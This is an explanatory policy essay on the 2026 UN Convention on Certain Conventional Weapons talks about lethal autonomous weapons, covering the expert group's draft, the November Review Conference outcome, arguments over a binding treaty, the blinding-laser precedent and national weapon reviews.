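Unlike superintelligence, some autonomous weapons already exist. Once someone activates them, they select and attack targets without further human intervention. Since about 1980, warships have carried guns that can shoot down incoming missiles on their own. The newer worry is drones that search for vehicles or people to attack. Activists say such drones have struck targets in a few conflicts, but armies have not yet used them widely, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

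Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. The treaty restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. Members add a separate protocol for each kind of weapon, and a protocol binds only the states that join it.

### From expert meetings to an agreed text

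Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts that the members agreed in 2013 to hold informal meetings of experts, which took place in each of the next three years. A review conference in 2016 then set up a formal group of governmental experts. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven principles, including that humans remain responsible for the use of these weapons, but it could not agree on what should follow from them. In 2023 the members gave it the narrower task of writing the elements of a possible instrument without settling whether it would be binding.

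The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated a draft and revised it from session to session. He told Reuters in March 2026 that if states waited, they could be too late, because "we will be overtaken by technological developments" (*Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (2026)). By early September, more than 70 states supported the draft as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group adopted the draft's elements by consensus on 4 September.

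The elements describe a weapon that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator intervening. They exclude cases where the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and time. The elements call on states to keep these weapons under responsible human command, limit what kinds of target they can attack and when and where, and be able to switch them off where feasible. States should also guard against operators trusting the weapons too readily.

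The Washington Post, citing three people familiar with the talks and documents it had seen, reported that American and Russian diplomats removed several safeguards from earlier drafts on the last day. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a summary for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, lists requirements that the weapons behave predictably and reliably, that users consider ethics, and that a person check military targets identified by AI before a strike.

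### The decision of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November until the early hours of 21 November. Members brought very different proposals for what the experts should do next. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, compares these proposals with the final document.

| Proposal or decision | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting time |
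|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Brazil and five others | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Compromise put to the conference | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| What members adopted | An instrument whose legal nature is open | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

Members told the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" that explains how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons and how states should put it into practice. The experts' 2023 task did not extend to writing the instrument itself. In 2028 they will recommend its legal form, including whether members should adopt it as a binding protocol. Members have not promised to ban anything or to make the instrument binding. Their decision does not contain the word "negotiate", although ABC Color's *CICR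 lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) reported that they had opened formal negotiations.

Reports also differ on who prevented a stronger decision. The final document names no objecting state. The conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said only that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). Reuters, in The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), listed the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding measures and around 100 countries as supporters. The Associated Press reported that advocacy groups mainly blamed Russia.

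*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account. At about two o'clock on the last night, the draft no longer included a commitment to a treaty, but it still referred to negotiating an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both phrases, and they were gone by half past three. The meeting was closed, and Løvold's publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty. But his account fits the president's remark and the Associated Press report, so Russia most likely forced the final change of wording. The United States had also asked in writing for a non-binding document, and its objection alone would have been enough to block a binding treaty.

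### A fixed place on the agenda and a veto for everyone

The convention gives autonomous weapons a regular place on governments' agendas. Members meet every year and hold a review conference about every five years. The experts' mandate was due to end in 2026, so members had to decide that November whether to renew it, regardless of who was in power at home.

A determined member can still disrupt the schedule. In 2024 Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if they restricted observers, so the annual meeting took place informally (Varella 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). The 2025 meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to the monitoring group Reaching Critical Will. The 2026 conference never adopted an agenda. It renewed the experts' mandate but could not formally review how the convention and its existing protocols were working.

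Members decide by consensus, so one objection is enough to stop a proposal. If each of the 128 members independently had a 1% chance of objecting, the proposal would have only a 28% chance of passing. The expert group also decides by consensus, so in 2028 a single state could stop it from recommending a protocol or stop members from adopting one.

The United Nations General Assembly decides by majority vote. On 29 October 2026, its disarmament committee voted 163 to five, with nine abstentions, to call on the convention's members to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained. Two years earlier, only Russia, Belarus and North Korea had opposed the Assembly's resolution on these weapons, according to Fakti's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*. The Assembly's resolution, however, does not oblige the convention's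 members to do anything.

Members of the convention do not have to join its protocols, and seventeen have stayed out of the one on blinding lasers. A state may still block a new protocol because a ban can harm even states that do not join it. Allies that have joined may refuse to take part in operations with the weapon, companies may stop supplying parts, and courts may eventually treat the ban as binding on everyone.

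The majority could also write a treaty outside the convention. After the convention's members failed to agree in 1996 to ban anti-personnel landmines, Canada invited willing states to draft a separate treaty, which they signed the following year. Løvold wants supporters of rules on autonomous weapons to do the same. The mine ban changed what many armies bought, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. Between December 2025 and February 2026, five European countries that border Russia left it. Japan has argued that rules will work only if the countries with advanced technology take part, which is a reason to continue talks in the convention, where each of them has a veto.

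### The case against a binding treaty

Opponents of binding rules point out that the law of war already covers these weapons. It forbids attacks that do not distinguish between soldiers and civilians, and attacks likely to cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. A commander who releases a drone over a crowded market breaks that law whether she or the drone picked the target. In a paper submitted before the conference, the United States argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, and that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians if armies use them well. It preferred a non-binding document because states could apply it without waiting for ratification and revise it as the technology changed.

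Defining the weapons is also difficult. A ship's gun that fires at any incoming missile selects its own targets, but few people want to ban it. If an officer sends a drone to hit any radar transmitting within ten kilometres, people could disagree about whether she or the drone chose the target. A broad definition could outlaw missile defences, and a narrow one could let an army comply by having an operator approve a list of a thousand targets in a few minutes.

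Another obstacle is that rivals could cheat. A drone that needs a person's approval to attack may look the same as one that does not, since the only difference could be in the software. In Ukraine, both armies jam the radio links between drones and their operators, so a drone that can finish an attack after losing contact is very useful. A country that gave up this ability could lose battles to a neighbour that had secretly kept it.

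### The case for one

Supporters of binding rules reply that existing law does not specify how much control a commander must have. Users of autonomous weapons will probably not know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026). One army might let a drone search for targets over one square kilometre for an hour, and another over a whole province for a week. Both could claim to have taken proper care, and no specific rule would settle which was right.

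The ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose behaviour users cannot predict, and to restrict the rest. This partly addresses the definition problem, because a gun that fires only at missiles would stay legal. A News reports that, according to the UN human rights office, armed groups and criminals could more easily obtain weapons that target people if there is no ban. Campaigners think a ban will become harder to agree each year, as armies train with the weapons and manufacturers invest in them. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) accuses some states of using the consensus rule to block progress.

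The argument about definitions has weakened, because in September even the opponents of binding rules agreed on a working description. The claim that existing law is enough holds only if general principles can settle disputes about particular weapons, and they did not settle the one over blinding lasers. The opponents' best argument is the fear of cheating, because nobody has a convincing answer to it yet.

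### How states banned blinding lasers

In the 1980s several countries were developing lasers that could permanently blind enemy soldiers. US Army lawyers concluded in 1988 that existing law allowed such weapons. Sweden, the ICRC and human rights groups pressed for a ban, which the United States resisted until September 1995. The next month the convention's members adopted a protocol by consensus. It prohibits the use of laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness and bars states from transferring them to anyone. At the time, a Chinese company was already advertising a portable version, but no army had used such weapons widely. By May 2026, 111 states had joined the protocol, and blinding lasers have not become ordinary military equipment.

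The consensus rule was the same in 1995, so it cannot by itself explain the failure to ban autonomous weapons. Starting early is not enough either, since talks began in 2014, when few armies had drones that could choose their own targets, and have produced no ban after twelve years.

The most important difference is that the protocol on blinding lasers required armies to give up less than binding rules on autonomous weapons would. Soldiers have many other ways to disable an enemy, and the protocol let them keep lasers for measuring distance or damaging sensors, even if these sometimes blind people by accident. Autonomy, however, could make many weapons more effective, including drones, submarines and air defences, and it is most valuable where an enemy jams communications.

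The ban on blinding lasers was also easier to agree because the weapon had a single purpose and left distinctive injuries. An army that blinded dozens of soldiers with lasers would have had trouble hiding it, but a wrecked drone may not show whether a person approved its last attack. Relations between the great powers were also much better in 1995 than in 2026, though that might matter less if restricting autonomous weapons meant giving up little military advantage.

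### The duty to review new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, already requires more than 170 states to review new weapons before using them. A state that develops or acquires a weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

The weakness of Article 36 is that each state reviews its own weapons. It does not require an independent board, a public report or an outside check, and only a small minority of the states it binds are known to hold regular reviews. Even an honest review may approve a weapon that most countries would want to ban, as when the US Army's lawyers approved lasers.

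Autonomous weapons are also hard to test. To be 95% confident that a drone mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank less than once in 1,000 encounters, reviewers would need about 3,000 test encounters in a row without a mistake. The result would hold only for conditions like those in the tests, so snow, smoke or a new kind of bus could make it unreliable. A software update could too, and an army at war may update its drones every few weeks.

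Few governments publish their Article 36 reviews, so outsiders can rarely tell whether a review changed a weapon or stopped a purchase. States could strengthen Article 36 by exchanging their review methods and a summary of each result. This would also let governments that oppose a treaty show how well existing law works.

### The Pentagon's second check

The United States has not joined Additional Protocol I, but its armed forces have done their own legal reviews since 1974. Autonomous weapons are also subject to Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

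Senior US officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before troops receive it, unless it is exempt. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals. The under secretary responsible for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary responsible for acquisition joins them for the second. They consider, for example, whether the weapon will stop or prompt an operator for instructions if it cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended.

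Whether a weapon needs this review depends on what it does. A missile that attacks only targets a person has selected is exempt, as are a supervised gun that protects a ship or base from incoming missiles and a system that uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. A drone that searches a valley for tanks and attacks any it finds would need both approvals. An approved weapon needs a new review if changes to its software, targets or surroundings make it substantially different.

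The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, when there is an urgent military need. The check can therefore be lost in wartime, when commanders are most tempted to take risks. The department does not routinely publish which weapons have gone to senior review or whether officials refused any, so it is unclear whether the directive has changed any decisions.

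The directive has lasted through three changes of president, but the government can rewrite this internal rule without asking Congress. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update it within 90 days. According to 谭, no new version had appeared by late September. 谭 also cites the Post's finding that several of the directive's current provisions resemble those that diplomats cut from the Geneva text. American officials may have wanted to avoid promising other countries something they were about to change at home, though this is only a guess. If the new version keeps the senior review, a general dislike of international commitments will seem a more likely reason for the cuts.

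### Is the delay short-sighted?

The United States and Russia, the main opponents of binding rules, care about the result of the talks but want a different outcome from supporters of such rules. Each brought about ten lawyers to the final stage of the September talks and made changes to the text so quickly that smaller delegations struggled to keep up. Governments that were simply neglecting a distant danger would probably have sent junior staff and paid little attention to the text.

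An example with invented numbers shows how rivalry and impatience combine. Suppose two rivals promise not to use autonomous weapons. If both keep the promise, each gets 3 points of benefit a year. If both break it, each gets 2. If only one breaks it, the cheat gets 4 and the other gets 1. Compared with keeping the promise, a cheat therefore gains a point a year until the rival finds out and does the same, and then loses a point a year.

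| Time until the rival finds out | Cheating pays if the government's discount rate is |
|---|---|
| 1 year | above 100% |
| 10 years | above about 7.2% |
| 20 years | above about 3.5% |
| Never | any rate at all |

Military rivalry is the main reason states have not agreed binding rules on autonomous weapons. If a government's rival can discover cheating quickly, even a very impatient government does better by keeping its promise. If discovery takes decades, only a patient government does. If discovery is impossible, even a government that cared as much about 2056 as about today would cheat, and would expect its rival to cheat too. Autonomous weapons are currently close to this last case, because nobody can reliably tell from outside whether a drone waits for a person's approval before attacking.

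Short-termism probably makes agreement harder. A country with the best drones today gains from having no rules, and may give too little weight to a future in which its rivals and armed groups have equally good ones. States also seem to be in little hurry, since the experts meet for ten days a year and so have only twenty days of meetings before their report is due. Even the states that support binding rules have not yet been willing to start negotiating a separate treaty.

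Greater patience alone would not produce a treaty that the military powers would obey. Better verification might do more. Each weapon could, for instance, keep a tamper-proof record of who approved an attack and when, which would let inspectors investigate a suspicious strike within months. But armies would be reluctant to hand over these records because the data could also reveal tactics, and a state planning to cheat could leave the recorder out of some of its drones.
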